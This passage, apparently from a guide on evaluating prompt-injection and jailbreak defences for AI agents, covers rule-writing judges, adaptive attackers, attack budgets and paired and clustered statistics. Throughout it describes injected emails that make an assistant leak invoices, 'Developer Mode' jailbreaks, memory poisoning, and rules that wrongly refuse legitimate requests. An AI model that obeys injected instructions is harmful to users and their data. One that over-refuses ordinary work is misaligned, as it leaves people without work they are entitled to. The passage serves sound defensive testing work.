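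An attack test greatly understates this problem because it contains little ordinary work. Suppose the office assistant handles 5,000 ordinary tasks and 50 attacks a week, and 15 of the attacks succeed. A judge that catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would store about 14 successful attacks and 50 false alarms as lessons, so nearly four out of five lessons would be wrong. In the team's 400 test episodes under the old rules, the same judge would flag 108 successful attacks and raise about three false alarms.

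The simplest test is to run the update process on ordinary work with no attacks, so that every rule it writes comes from a false alarm. The team can read those rules, count them, and check how many legitimate requests the assistant refuses with them in place.

### One model as judge, rule-writer and scorer

If the same model judges episodes for the update process and scores the test, the test can hide that model's blind spots. Suppose that under the old rules the assistant forwards invoices to the attacker in 90 of 400 episodes and paraphrases their contents for the attacker in another 30, and that the model doesn't count a paraphrase as a leak. The update process then learns only from the 90. The new rules cut these to 18 and leave the 30 paraphrases as they were, so the true ASR falls from 30% to 12%, but the measured ASR falls from 22.5% to 4.5%. The reduction in percentage points is correct,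 but the team would think it had removed 80% of successful attacks when it had removed 60%, and it wouldn't learn that most of the remaining ones are paraphrases.

SED avoids the worst version of this problem because a separate grader produces the published scores. Its agent and judge still share a base model, which could limit what SED learns, since a model that misses a harmful step while acting may also miss it while judging. The judge has an advantage, though, because it sees how the episode ended. Le and colleagues did not test whether a better or more specialised judge would improve the defence.

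Noor and Jiang used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to judge episodes, write policies and run the breadth check, while AgentDojo's programs scored the results. They tried to deceive the judge with forged records of harmful actions in ten cases, and it judged all ten correctly. It also detected the harm in all three cases where they split it into innocent-looking steps. These results are encouraging, but 13 cases are few, and they also saw the judge make mistakes about legitimate work.

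A team can check the scoring by having a model from another family rescore the saved transcripts. Choi and colleagues replayed all 14,584 of their stored judge calls with GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini 3 Flash. On AgentHarm, no result changed by more than 0.3 points, but the judge there mostly had to decide whether an agent had refused, which is easier than deciding whether harm occurred. On HarmBench without a guard, where many responses were encoded, the measured attack success rate was 10.4 points higher with the second judge. Rescoring also can't show what the update process failed to learn. To find out, the team has to rerun the update process with a different judge and see whether it produces rules against anything new.

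### Names and phrases copied from the update episodes

A rule can be too narrow as well as too broad. If it mentions the attacker's address or repeats a phrase from the planted email, it may stop working when the attacker changes that detail.

SED's records show where this could begin. For every harmful episode, the judge fills in a list called the "stable signature". For the Developer Mode request about the 2020 election, the list includes "Developer Mode Output", "ballot dumps" and "ballot mules". The first phrase might well recur in other attacks of this type, but the other two are specific to the topic of this request. The policy that SED wrote is mostly general. It includes the name "QianWen in Developer Mode", which also appears in the recorded episode, but only as an example of a fictional mode without restrictions.

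Copied words can also affect which policies the agent receives, because SED selects policies by comparing their text with the request. A policy full of election terms may match a question about elections more closely than it matches the same trick applied to malware. Le and colleagues say that SED still fails in part because it doesn't always retrieve a relevant policy, and that this is common when an attack takes a new surface form.

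Copying would be more dangerous if an attacker could get an instruction stored inside the defence. Noor and Jiang tried this, but the attempt failed because SED described the attack in general terms instead of repeating the planted text. So copied phrases in the records don't necessarily reach the rules, and a team has to check the rules themselves.

### State carried from one arm into another

Even good rules can get a misleading score if data stored during one arm of the test affects the next. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which an agent stores untrusted content during a harmless session and later treats it as an instruction. If the office assistant keeps notes between sessions, an instruction it saved under the old rules could succeed in an episode under the new ones. A note that a certain sender is suspicious would have the opposite effect, helping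 whichever version runs second.

Counters can also affect the comparison, because SED can rewrite a policy with a poor record from its fifth retrieval on. If a policy finishes the first arm with one success in four retrievals, a single failure in the second arm will trigger a rewrite. The two arms' rules would then differ for a reason unrelated to the update. A switch that stops SED from adding policies may not stop it from updating the counters or rewriting existing policies.

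Ordinary work between tests can also hide a flaw. The poisoned agent partly recovered during a run of harmless episodes, so a team that tested legitimate requests only at the end of such a run would underestimate the initial damage.

Before every episode, the team should restore the mailbox, the stored policies and their counters, the assistant's notes and conversation history, and any search index or cached answers. A program can compute a fingerprint of this data and stop the test if it doesn't match the saved copy's. The fingerprint doesn't cover state held by an outside supplier, so the team should also run some of the old-rule episodes twice, once before the new-rule episodes and once after. A consistent difference between the two old-rule runs would suggest that something has carried over or that the service has changed.

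### Checking the rules before release

The team can start by reading the rules beside the text of the update and test episodes. A program can list every name, address and run of several words that the rules share with the episodes. A phrase that a rule shares with a test episode but not with any update episode is a warning that test material has leaked. The team should also check whether each rule restricts an action in all cases or only when someone other than the user requests it.

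Next, the team renames the people, companies and addresses in the known attacks, consistently throughout the mailbox. It runs the renamed attacks under both the old and new rules, because a new name may make an attack more or less convincing. In the earlier results, the eight known instructions succeeded in 72 of 160 episodes under the old rules and six under the new ones. Suppose the renamed copies succeed in 70 episodes under the old rules and 40 under the new ones. The update then prevents 66 successes with the original names but only 30 with the new names, so more than half of its effect on these attacks depended on the names. The team also puts the attacker's original company name into a legitimate request. If the assistant refuses to pay a real supplier with that name, the rule is matching the name instead of the behaviour.

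Rewording comes after renaming because it changes more at once. Someone who hasn't read the rules rewrites each attack with the same goal but a different pretext, such as an audit request in place of a note from the user. The team keeps only the rewritten attacks that still work on the assistant when it has no rules. Dropping attacks that fail under the new rules would spoil the test.

People outside the team should preferably write the legitimate requests that resemble attacks. Membrane refused at most 6.1% of the harmless HarmBench counterparts that Choi and colleagues prepared themselves, but 33.5% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a public set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Without its memory, the same guard refused 56.9% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so the memory did reduce over-refusal. But the refusal rate depends so heavily on the prompts that a low rate on a team's own examples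 is weak evidence by itself that a guard rarely refuses legitimate requests.

To find out which rule causes a problem, the team removes the new rules one at a time. Suppose the update added three rules, and the team tests each version on the 400 attack episodes and on 20 legitimate requests that resemble attacks:

| Rules in force | Successful attacks | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
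| Old rules | 120 | 19 of 20 |
| Old rules plus all three new ones | 48 | 9 of 20 |
| Without "send no files outside the company" | 58 | 18 of 20 |
| Without "ignore notes from the user inside documents" | 96 | 9 of 20 |
| Without "forward nothing to Marlow Billing" | 48 | 9 of 20 |

The ban on outside addresses accounts for nine of the ten lost requests and prevents only ten attacks that the other rules miss. Two runs of the old rules differed by eight attacks, so chance may explain some of those ten. The team should rewrite this rule so that it applies only when someone other than the user asks for the files.

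Removing the rule about Marlow Billing changes nothing. The rule may be useless, or another rule may already cover the same attacks. The tester can find out by removing both rules together. Such overlap is likely in SED, which stores general rules above specific ones, so the tester should remove a general rule together with all the specific rules under it. When a policy is removed, SED also gives the agent the next matching policy in its place, so the tester has to record which policies the agent received.

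The check that takes the most work is to rebuild the update from different samples of the update episodes and in different orders, because the choice of episodes and chance variation in the writing can both affect the result. In the ten repetitions that Noor and Jiang used to evaluate the breadth check, SED proposed 25 policies after the same membership attack, of which 15 were properly limited and ten were too broad. A team that built its memory only once could easily have got an unusually good or bad set. Choi and colleagues reduced this risk by running each of Membrane's online tests in 15 different orders on HarmBench and eight on AgentHarm.

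When people write the rules, a second person can write another set from the same transcripts, or the same person can write one from a different selection of transcripts. If the versions differ widely in ASR or refusals, testing one of them reveals little about the method that produced it. A company that releases one fixed set of rules mainly needs results for that set. If the defence will keep rewriting its own rules, the variation between versions matters more, because the company will soon be relying on rules that nobody has tested.

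## Testing with attackers who respond to the update

All 20 injected instructions used to test the office assistant predate the new rules. An attacker whose email stops working will probably write another, and the tests so far can't show how well the new one will work. To find out, the team needs an adaptive attacker, someone who revises the attack in response to the defence in place.

### Attacks fitted to the old rules

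Attackers keep the wordings that work, so their attacks depend on the gaps in the rules they practised on. If an update closes those gaps, the attacks fail, even if the new rules have other gaps that nobody has looked for yet. Running the same attacks on both versions therefore favours the new rules, because the attacks were fitted only to the old ones.

The remedy is to prepare attacks twice. Suppose the team hires outside attackers and allows them 200 queries for each of the 20 instructions, where a query means planting one message in a copy of the mailbox and seeing what the assistant does. Half of the attackers practise on the old rules and half on the new. Each group then submits one wording per instruction, and the team plants it in all 20 tasks under both versions. These are invented results, with 400 episodes in each cell:

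| | Run on old rules | Run on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks prepared against old rules** | 160 (40%) | 20 (5%) |
| **Attacks prepared against new rules** | 72 (18%) | 132 (33%) |

The usual before-and-after test compares the cells in the top row, where the ASR falls by 35 points. An attacker who responds to the update moves from the top left cell to the bottom right, so the improvement against that attacker is only 7 points. The bottom row is misleading in the opposite direction. It makes the new rules look 15 points worse than the old ones, because the attacks in that row were fitted to the new rules.

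The bottom left cell is also a check on the attackers. If it had been 45%, the attacks prepared against the new rules would have beaten the old rules more often than the attacks designed for the old rules did. The first group would then have missed some good attacks, and 40% would be too low an estimate of how often attackers could beat the old rules.

The 7 points mean little unless both groups put in equal effort. The team should assign attackers at random and give them the same time, queries and information. If the same people attack both versions, half should start with the new rules, since they will learn about the assistant from whichever version they attack first. A program that learns from its attacks must start each search with an empty memory. The scored runs must be separate from the practice runs, because a wording that did well in practice may have succeeded by chance.

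In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how well attacks carry over from one model to another. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as assessing a vendor or drafting replies to support tickets. They then replayed 62 successful sequences of messages three times on each model. The sequences succeeded in 67.2% of replays against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two.

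Attacks that had beaten Gemini worked again on Gemini in 84 of 114 replays and on Opus in three, so those replays alone make Opus look 28 times as secure. When attackers could adapt to each model, they beat Gemini 16.8% of the time and Opus 7.9%, a ratio of about two. Attacks sometimes carry over better from one model to another, and those that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays. These comparisons are between different models rather than two versions of one set of rules, but a team that tests an update only with attacks that beat the old version can exaggerate the improvement in the same way.

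### Successive versions of Gemini

Google DeepMind runs automated adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for Gemini 2.5, which the company had trained to resist prompt injection. The researchers first tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

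They then had three attack programs prepare new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The goal was to make the agent leak a passport number through an email or a calendar entry:

| Attack program | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell by about 47% on average, which matches the fall in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best program to target. With TAP, the success rate fell by 46 points for email but only 5 for the calendar. TAP also needed fewer queries to find its best calendar attack, 2,160 on Gemini 2.5 compared with 4,320 on Gemini 2.0.

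The training had included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why TAP still did so well on the calendar. It can't be the whole explanation, because Beam Search failed on both. The set of 1,799 prompts covered more tools and more kinds of private data than the table, so the 18% isn't directly comparable with the 94.6%. Still, Shi and colleagues concluded that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness. They tested the model without the other protections it has in Google's products.

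In the calendar scenario, a written warning protected the model better than the training did. When the prompt told the model not to reveal private information, TAP's attack success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But such a warning could hinder users who want an agent to share private information with people they trust.

### The attacker's budget

An ASR for an adaptive attacker is hard to interpret without the attacker's budget. The budget includes the number of queries, the number of rounds (each an attempt followed by a chance to revise it), and what the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who see only a model's output, those who also see the probabilities behind it, and those who have the model itself.

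If the update changes written rules, the team also has to say whether the attackers have read them. Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how the defence works. If the team shows one group of attackers the new rules, it should show the other group the old ones. The feedback attackers get also matters. Jain and colleagues' attackers received the scoring program's feedback after every round, which a real attacker may not get.

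The number of rounds completely changed the results of that benchmark. Each attack could last up to 15 rounds, and Jain and colleagues calculated what the ASR would have been with earlier cut-offs:

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

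A one-round test would have made all three models look almost perfectly secure. Opus does worse than GPT-5.4 at three rounds and better at 15, though both differences could easily be chance. The overall rate was still rising when the attacks stopped. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published with ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, so the exact figures have varied between versions of the work.)

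Extra rounds give an attacker more chances to succeed by luck, but they also let the attacker learn from earlier attempts. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues withheld the record of previous attempts and replies from some attackers. With 15 attempts each, attackers who had the record succeeded in 13 of 36 cases, while those without it never succeeded.

Testers can't safely calculate the ASR for one budget from the ASR for another. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate with 100 attempts would be above 99%.

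The team should therefore report the ASR as a curve. If the office assistant's attackers submit their best wording at several points during their practice, the results might look like this:

| Queries per instruction | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 6% |
| 50 | 33% | 17% |
| 200 | 40% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 43% |

The improvement is 18 points for an attacker with ten queries and 1 point for an attacker with 1,000. The table also shows that reaching 33% takes 50 queries under the old rules and 200 under the new ones, four times as many. That extra work could be valuable if the company can detect and block an attacker within the first 50 queries, but it won't help much if attackers can practise on their own copy of the assistant.

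Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets and got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Testing with large budgets is a good way to find out whether a determined attacker can succeed. It is less useful for comparing two versions of a defence, because both may have success rates above 90% even if one takes far more work to beat.

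### Updates tested against adaptive attackers

Jain and colleagues also tested a small rule update, a paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. They let the attacker adapt separately to the versions with and without the paragraph. Across six scenarios and three defending models, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 (40.7%) to 70 of 270 (25.9%).

The benefit was uneven. Of the 40 attack successes that disappeared, 23 came from two scenarios in which the attacker faked authority, and all 23 were against Gemini. In a scenario about keeping another user's password secret, 18 of 45 attacks succeeded both before and after the update. The share of helpful replies to ordinary requests hardly changed (22 of 30 before, 23 of 30 after), but those requests covered only ten topics. A rule against later contradictions might make an assistant ignore a genuine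 correction, and a test this small could miss that.

SED's results against AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming are also results against attackers who respond, each with a fixed number of queries for every harmful request. The figures given earlier came from an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Le and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other models:

| Attack program | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
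|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% → 17.8% | 30.3% → 7.1% | 19.4% → 10.4% |
| X-Teaming | 50.0% → 7.8% | 15.6% → 8.5% | 28.1% → 10.5% |

SED lowers the attack success rate to between 7% and 18% in every case. The reduction ranges from 7 to 80 percentage points, mainly because the models' rates without SED vary so much. The DeepSeek figures are therefore a poor guide to how much SED would help a model that already resists these attacks.

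The attacks that still succeeded against SED also took more attempts. In a run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without a defence, after a median of three attempts. With SED it succeeded on ten, after a median of 11.5. These medians cover only the successes, which were nearly all of the requests without a defence but only a tenth of them with SED. Over all 100 requests, the median with SED lies beyond the point where the attacker gave up. A fairer summary is that at least 49 requests had succeeded within three attempts without a defence, and only five had succeeded within 11 attempts with SED.

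Both attack programs saw only the agent's replies. An attacker who had read SED's policies might do better, but these experiments don't test that. SED's library also changed during the attacks, so filling in all four cells of the attack-by-defence table would require a frozen copy, like the one in Le and colleagues' control.

### When the adaptive attack fails

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against rules about which calls the agent may make. A language model writes those rules, and a conventional program enforces them. On AgentDojo, with an agent based on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, they ran three of the four possible combinations:

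| | Standard attack | Hand-made adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 25.8% | not run |
| **Progent** | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The left column shows that Progent stopped most of the standard attacks. The 2.6% for the adaptive attack is much harder to interpret because the control is missing: we don't know how often that attack would have succeeded against the undefended agent. If it would have succeeded 25% of the time, Progent stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would have worked. If it would have succeeded only 3% of the time, the attack was weak and the test provides almost no evidence about Progent.

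Narisetty and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was the attack, because trying to deceive the model that writes the rules may have made the planted instruction less persuasive to the agent. They also note that they tested only one defence, one weak model and one attack template, and didn't try an optimised attack or one that uses only actions the rules already allow. In one of the three simulated workplaces, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The results hardly varied over three runs, but this shows only that repeating the same attack gives similar results. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

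A rough calculation shows how much a control strengthens the evidence from a failed attack. Suppose a strong defence stops every attack, and an attacker has a 30% chance of being good enough to beat a weak one. The attacker then has a 70% chance of failing against a weak defence, so a failure is only about 1.4 times as likely against a strong defence as against a weak one. If the same attacker has just beaten a similar control, we might raise the 30% to 90%, and a failure would then be 10 times as likely against a strong defence.

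Three useful controls for the office assistant are the old rules, no rules, and a copy of the new rules from which the team has secretly removed an important one. If the attackers can't find the hole this leaves, their failure against the full rules isn't reassuring.

Adapting an attack to a defence can even make the attack less effective. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three attack programs. In eight of the 24 combinations, attacks prepared against the defended model did worse than attacks prepared against the undefended one. The researchers suspect that some defences remain vulnerable but give the attack program poor feedback to learn from. Jain and colleagues found a similar effect in models that remembered the conversation. Attackers succeeded in 8 of 54 cases with instructions written for such models, compared with 17 with instructions written for models without a memory.

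A real attacker would use whichever attack worked, so the tester should run both the old and new attacks against each version and report the results of the more successful set. For Progent, the 4.2% is a better estimate than the 2.6%.

### What fixed attack sets are good for

A fixed set of attacks is repeatable and takes little compute to run. Jain and colleagues' replayed attacks took about seven model calls each, while their adaptive attacks took about 28. Shi and colleagues limited their comparison of eight defences to one scenario because of the compute required. Adaptive attacks also give less stable results. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, 53 of 315 attacks succeeded with Opus as the attacker and only 17 with GPT-5.4, so changing the attacker between two tests could easily hide the effect of an update.

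Fixed sets of attacks are particularly good at catching regressions, where the new rules let through an attack that the old ones stopped. If the attack works on several reruns, the team has found a real fault and can reproduce it while fixing it. But a fixed set, however large, can't support a claim about how the defence performs against attackers who adapt.

Many attackers don't adapt, and an update that stops them is worth having. If a tenth of the attacks on the office assistant come from people who respond to the new rules, the expected fall in the ASR is 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 7, or about 32 points. If half of them do, it is 21 points. But the share of attacks that adapt can change quickly, because one capable attacker can supply many others. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 preparing a highly successful attack against the undefended Gemini 2.0, and they designed their attacks to work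 on many users at once.

It makes sense to run the fixed set after every rule change and test with adaptive attackers before important releases. The team can then add successful new attacks to the fixed set to catch later regressions. It should record which version each attack was prepared against, because the 132 successful attacks against the current rules will make the next update look better than it is, just as the old attacks did for this one.

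## Computing the change and its uncertainty

On the 240 episodes with unseen instructions, 48 attacks succeeded under the office assistant's old rules and 42 under the new. The team ran every episode under both versions, so it can sort the results into pairs:

| | Attack succeeds under new rules | Attack fails under new rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds under old rules** | 30 | 18 |
| **Attack fails under old rules** | 12 | 180 |

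Eighteen attacks stopped working and 12 started working. The net fall is six attacks, or 2.5 percentage points.

### Counting the episodes that changed

McNemar's test, the standard test for such a table, uses only the 30 episodes whose outcome changed. The other 210 ended the same way under both versions, so they don't favour either. If the two versions are equally good, each changed episode is as likely to have gone one way as the other. The chance of 30 such episodes splitting 18 to 12 or more unevenly is then about 0.36, which is the test's exact two-sided p-value. To get below the conventional limit of 0.05, the team would have needed a split of at least 21 to 9.

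When very few episodes change, the test can't reach that limit. If five attacks stop working and none start, the p-value is 0.0625. Six changes, all in the same direction, give a p-value of 0.03.

The p-value doesn't show how large the change might be, so the team also needs a confidence interval. Let b be the number of attacks that succeeded only under the old rules, c the number that succeeded only under the new ones, and n the number of pairs. Then

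change = (c − b)/n,

standard error = √[(b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)²] / √n.

The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between the estimate and the true value. Here the change is −2.5 points and the standard error is about 2.3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −7.0 to +2.0 points.

If the team had kept only the totals of 48 and 42, it would have had to treat the two versions as separate samples, and the interval would be ±7.0 points instead of ±4.5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing because it requires no extra test runs and removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, two models must typically differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically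 significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### Twelve instructions, not 240 independent episodes

The interval of −7.0 to +2.0 assumes that the 240 pairs are independent. But each of the 12 instructions appears in 20 pairs, and a rule that stops an instruction in one task will probably stop it in others. Suppose the team sorts the changed episodes by instruction and finds that all 18 attacks that stopped working come from three instructions (nine, six and three attacks), and all 12 that started working come from three others (seven, three and two). The remaining six instructions show no change.

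The usual way to allow for such grouping is the design effect, the factor by which it increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of episodes per instruction, and ρ is the correlation between the paired differences of two episodes that share an instruction. In the team's results ρ is about 0.3, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 240 episodes therefore provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √6.7, or about 2.6, and the interval widens from ±4.5 to about ±11.5 points.

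Even that interval is slightly too narrow, because the team estimated the variation between instructions from only 12 of them. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with 2.20, the value from the t distribution for 12 groups. This gives ±13 points, an interval from −15.5 to +10.5. The new rules might have stopped most of the unfamiliar attacks or made the defence considerably worse.

When every instruction has the same number of episodes, the team can reach this interval more easily by calculating the change for each instruction and treating the 12 changes as its data. The changes are −45, −30, −15, +10, +15 and +35 points, and six zeros. Their mean is −2.5 points and their standard deviation is 20.5 points, so the standard error is 20.5/√12, or 5.9 points.

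For groups of unequal size, Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that sums the products of the deviations for every pair of episodes in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

Another method is to resample by instruction. A program draws 12 instructions at random from the team's 12, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 20 pairs for every instruction it draws, calculates the change, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling single episodes instead would break up the groups and bring back the false precision.

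Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this method to measure whether fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Two of Kaplan's three sets of test questions have 30 questions in six wordings each, and the program resamples whole questions. To check the intervals, Kaplan compared each of 40 model versions with itself. A 95% interval should wrongly exclude zero in about 5% of such comparisons, and on one set of questions it did so in two of the 40. This is reassuring, but the check doesn't cover real changes that vary from question to question, which are the kind of variation that matters most for the office assistant.

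With few groups, resampling gives intervals that are too narrow. For the team's 12 instructions, it gives about −14 to +8 points, compared with −15.5 to +10.5 from the t distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated data. Even with 100 independent questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and resampling also did badly. When the questions came in groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked at every sample size. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against resampling with fewer than 100 items, and his software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15. Miller accepts the ordinary formulas, but he is writing about benchmarks with many questions. The warnings apply to the team because it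 has only 12 instructions, despite having 240 episodes.

Published security tests often ignore grouping. Aleksandrov and colleagues compared agents working alone with agents talking to a simulated user, with 1,960 trials of each kind. They used Fisher's exact test, which treats every trial as independent and unpaired, but the trials repeat a small set of tasks across 14 models. (The paper describes 35 tasks and five runs of each, which would make 2,450 trials, so some tasks or runs must be missing from the count.) The 14-point difference is more than nine standard errors if the trials are independent, but only about two if results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, although pairing by task might restore some of the precision. The effect also varied greatly with the type of attack (59 points for phishing campaigns and about 20 for two other types), so a different mix of tasks could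 easily have produced a different average.

Sorting by instruction also lets the office assistant's team see that one instruction now works in seven tasks where it used to fail, and still works in every task where it worked before. Among 12 instructions, one such result could be chance, but the team should rerun that instruction several times under both versions before releasing the rules.

### Runs, instructions and builds

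Rerunning the same 240 episodes would give the team more data, but it would be of limited use. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose two models each answer a given question the same way every time, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. Repeating the test will always give 50 and 52. On another 100 questions, each score could easily differ by five, so the first model might score higher. Wang points out that some evaluations nevertheless report the variation between runs as their only measure of uncertainty.

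For the office assistant, even unlimited reruns would narrow the interval only from about ±11.5 points to ±11, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of instructions. Doubling the number of instructions to 24 would narrow it to about ±8. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't replace reruns or extra instructions, because Miller shows that it can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which reruns can't average away.

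The update itself is a further source of variation, since rebuilding it would give different rules. Each kind of claim therefore needs its own kind of repetition:

| Claim | What the team has to repeat |
|---|---|
| These rules stop more of these 240 attacks | Runs of both versions |
| These rules stop more attacks of this kind | Tests on new instructions |
| This way of writing rules produces better rules | The writing of the rules, with a test of each version on many instructions |

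The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the first two claims in its February 2026 guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second.

For the third claim, running one build a thousand times doesn't help, because it doesn't measure how the next build would perform. Suppose the team has five people write rules independently from the same transcripts, and the five versions change the ASR on the unseen instructions by −10, −6, −2.5, −1 and +1 points. The mean change is −3.7 points, and the 95% interval, calculated from the five results, is about −9 to +2. This interval describes the method's performance on these 12 instructions and would have to be wider to cover others.

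How much builds vary depends on how they are made. Kaplan fine-tuned a model twice on the same harmful medical advice, changing only the random seed, and the share of well-behaved answers fell by 12.1 and 12.4 points. The policies that SED wrote after a single attack varied much more. Noor and Jiang rebuilt the memory for each of their ten repetitions, so the 50 legitimate requests in each condition come from only ten builds. Without a remedy, the agent wrongly refused at least one request in every build. It did so in seven builds with the harmless example and in five with the breadth check.

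If we count builds, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.03 for the breadth check against no remedy and 0.21 for the harmless example. If we count all 50 requests as independent, both p-values are below 0.01. Counting builds overstates the uncertainty, because it treats a build that refused one request like a build that refused four, while treating the requests as independent understates it. Noor and Jiang also report that the breadth check narrowed nine of ten over-broad policies. A team that tested only one build would probably have missed the failure.

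A hierarchical model can account for several sources of variation at once by giving each instruction and each build its own effect, estimating how much these effects vary, and including that variation in the final interval. NIST recommends considering such models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published HiBayES, a framework for applying them to evaluation data. They often give narrower intervals than simpler methods, but they depend on more assumptions, and 12 instructions are too few for any model to estimate the variation between instructions precisely.

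There is still little official guidance specific to security tests. NIST sought comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until the end of March 2026. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing and agents from its scope, although it says that many of its practices also apply to agents. Software is less of an obstacle. *evalci* (2026) describes a library for paired and clustered comparisons and notes that every method in it is decades old.

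None of these intervals includes uncertainty about the judge. Kaplan had the same model score 600 replies twice, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, but that measures only how consistent one judge is with one prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) also counted the variation from changing the judge model or rewording its prompt. In his examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the true ones were two to three times as large. Running more episodes doesn't reduce this part of the error, but rescoring the saved transcripts with other judges and prompts gives an idea of its size.

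### When no attack succeeds

If an update stops every attack in the test, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the team could be certain that no attack will ever succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. With no successes in n independent attempts, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

3.84/(n + 3.84).

For 60 attempts this is 6.0%. The figure makes sense, because an attack with a 5% chance of success would fail 60 times in a row about once in 22 tests.

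Noor and Jiang found 0 successful injections in 60 trials, using one injected instruction in six tasks, each repeated ten times. If a task always ends the same way, the repetitions add nothing to the estimate of the injection success rate, and the upper limit based on six independent cases is 39%. The repetitions do provide evidence about SED's consistency, since the defence held in all ten builds, but the upper limit for the share of builds in which it would fail is still 28%. Because the experiment tested only one injected instruction, it gives no useful limit for others.

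APPA's record of no successful attacks in 600 episodes has the same weakness. If the episodes were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.6%, but they came from only 20 tasks. If the outcome depended entirely on the task, the limit would be 16%. The correct limit is probably between the two, but we can't calculate it from these results because correlation within a task can't be estimated when every result is the same.

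The team can rule out high success rates with fairly few attempts but needs many more to rule out low ones. An upper limit of 1% requires about 380 independent attempts without a success, and an upper limit of 0.1% requires about 3,800.

### How many instructions a test needs

At the usual 5% significance level, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change that is 2.8 times its standard error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which the result must exceed to be significant, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for it to do so in four tests out of five. Kaplan reports this minimum detectable change for each comparison, so that readers can tell how large a change a result of "no change" could have missed.

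The standard error for the office assistant is 5.9 points, so the minimum detectable change is about 16.5 points. Only 20% of the attacks succeeded under the old rules, so the update would have had to stop more than four-fifths of those successful attacks before a test with 12 instructions could be expected to detect the improvement. The team could have calculated this from a small pilot before running the test.

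To plan a better one, let s² be the variance of the paired differences, which is 0.124 in the table at the start of the section, and δ the change to be detected. The number of instructions needed is

7.85 × s² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (m × δ²),

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8, before rounding. This is Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to groups of equal size. With ρ still at 0.3, it gives:

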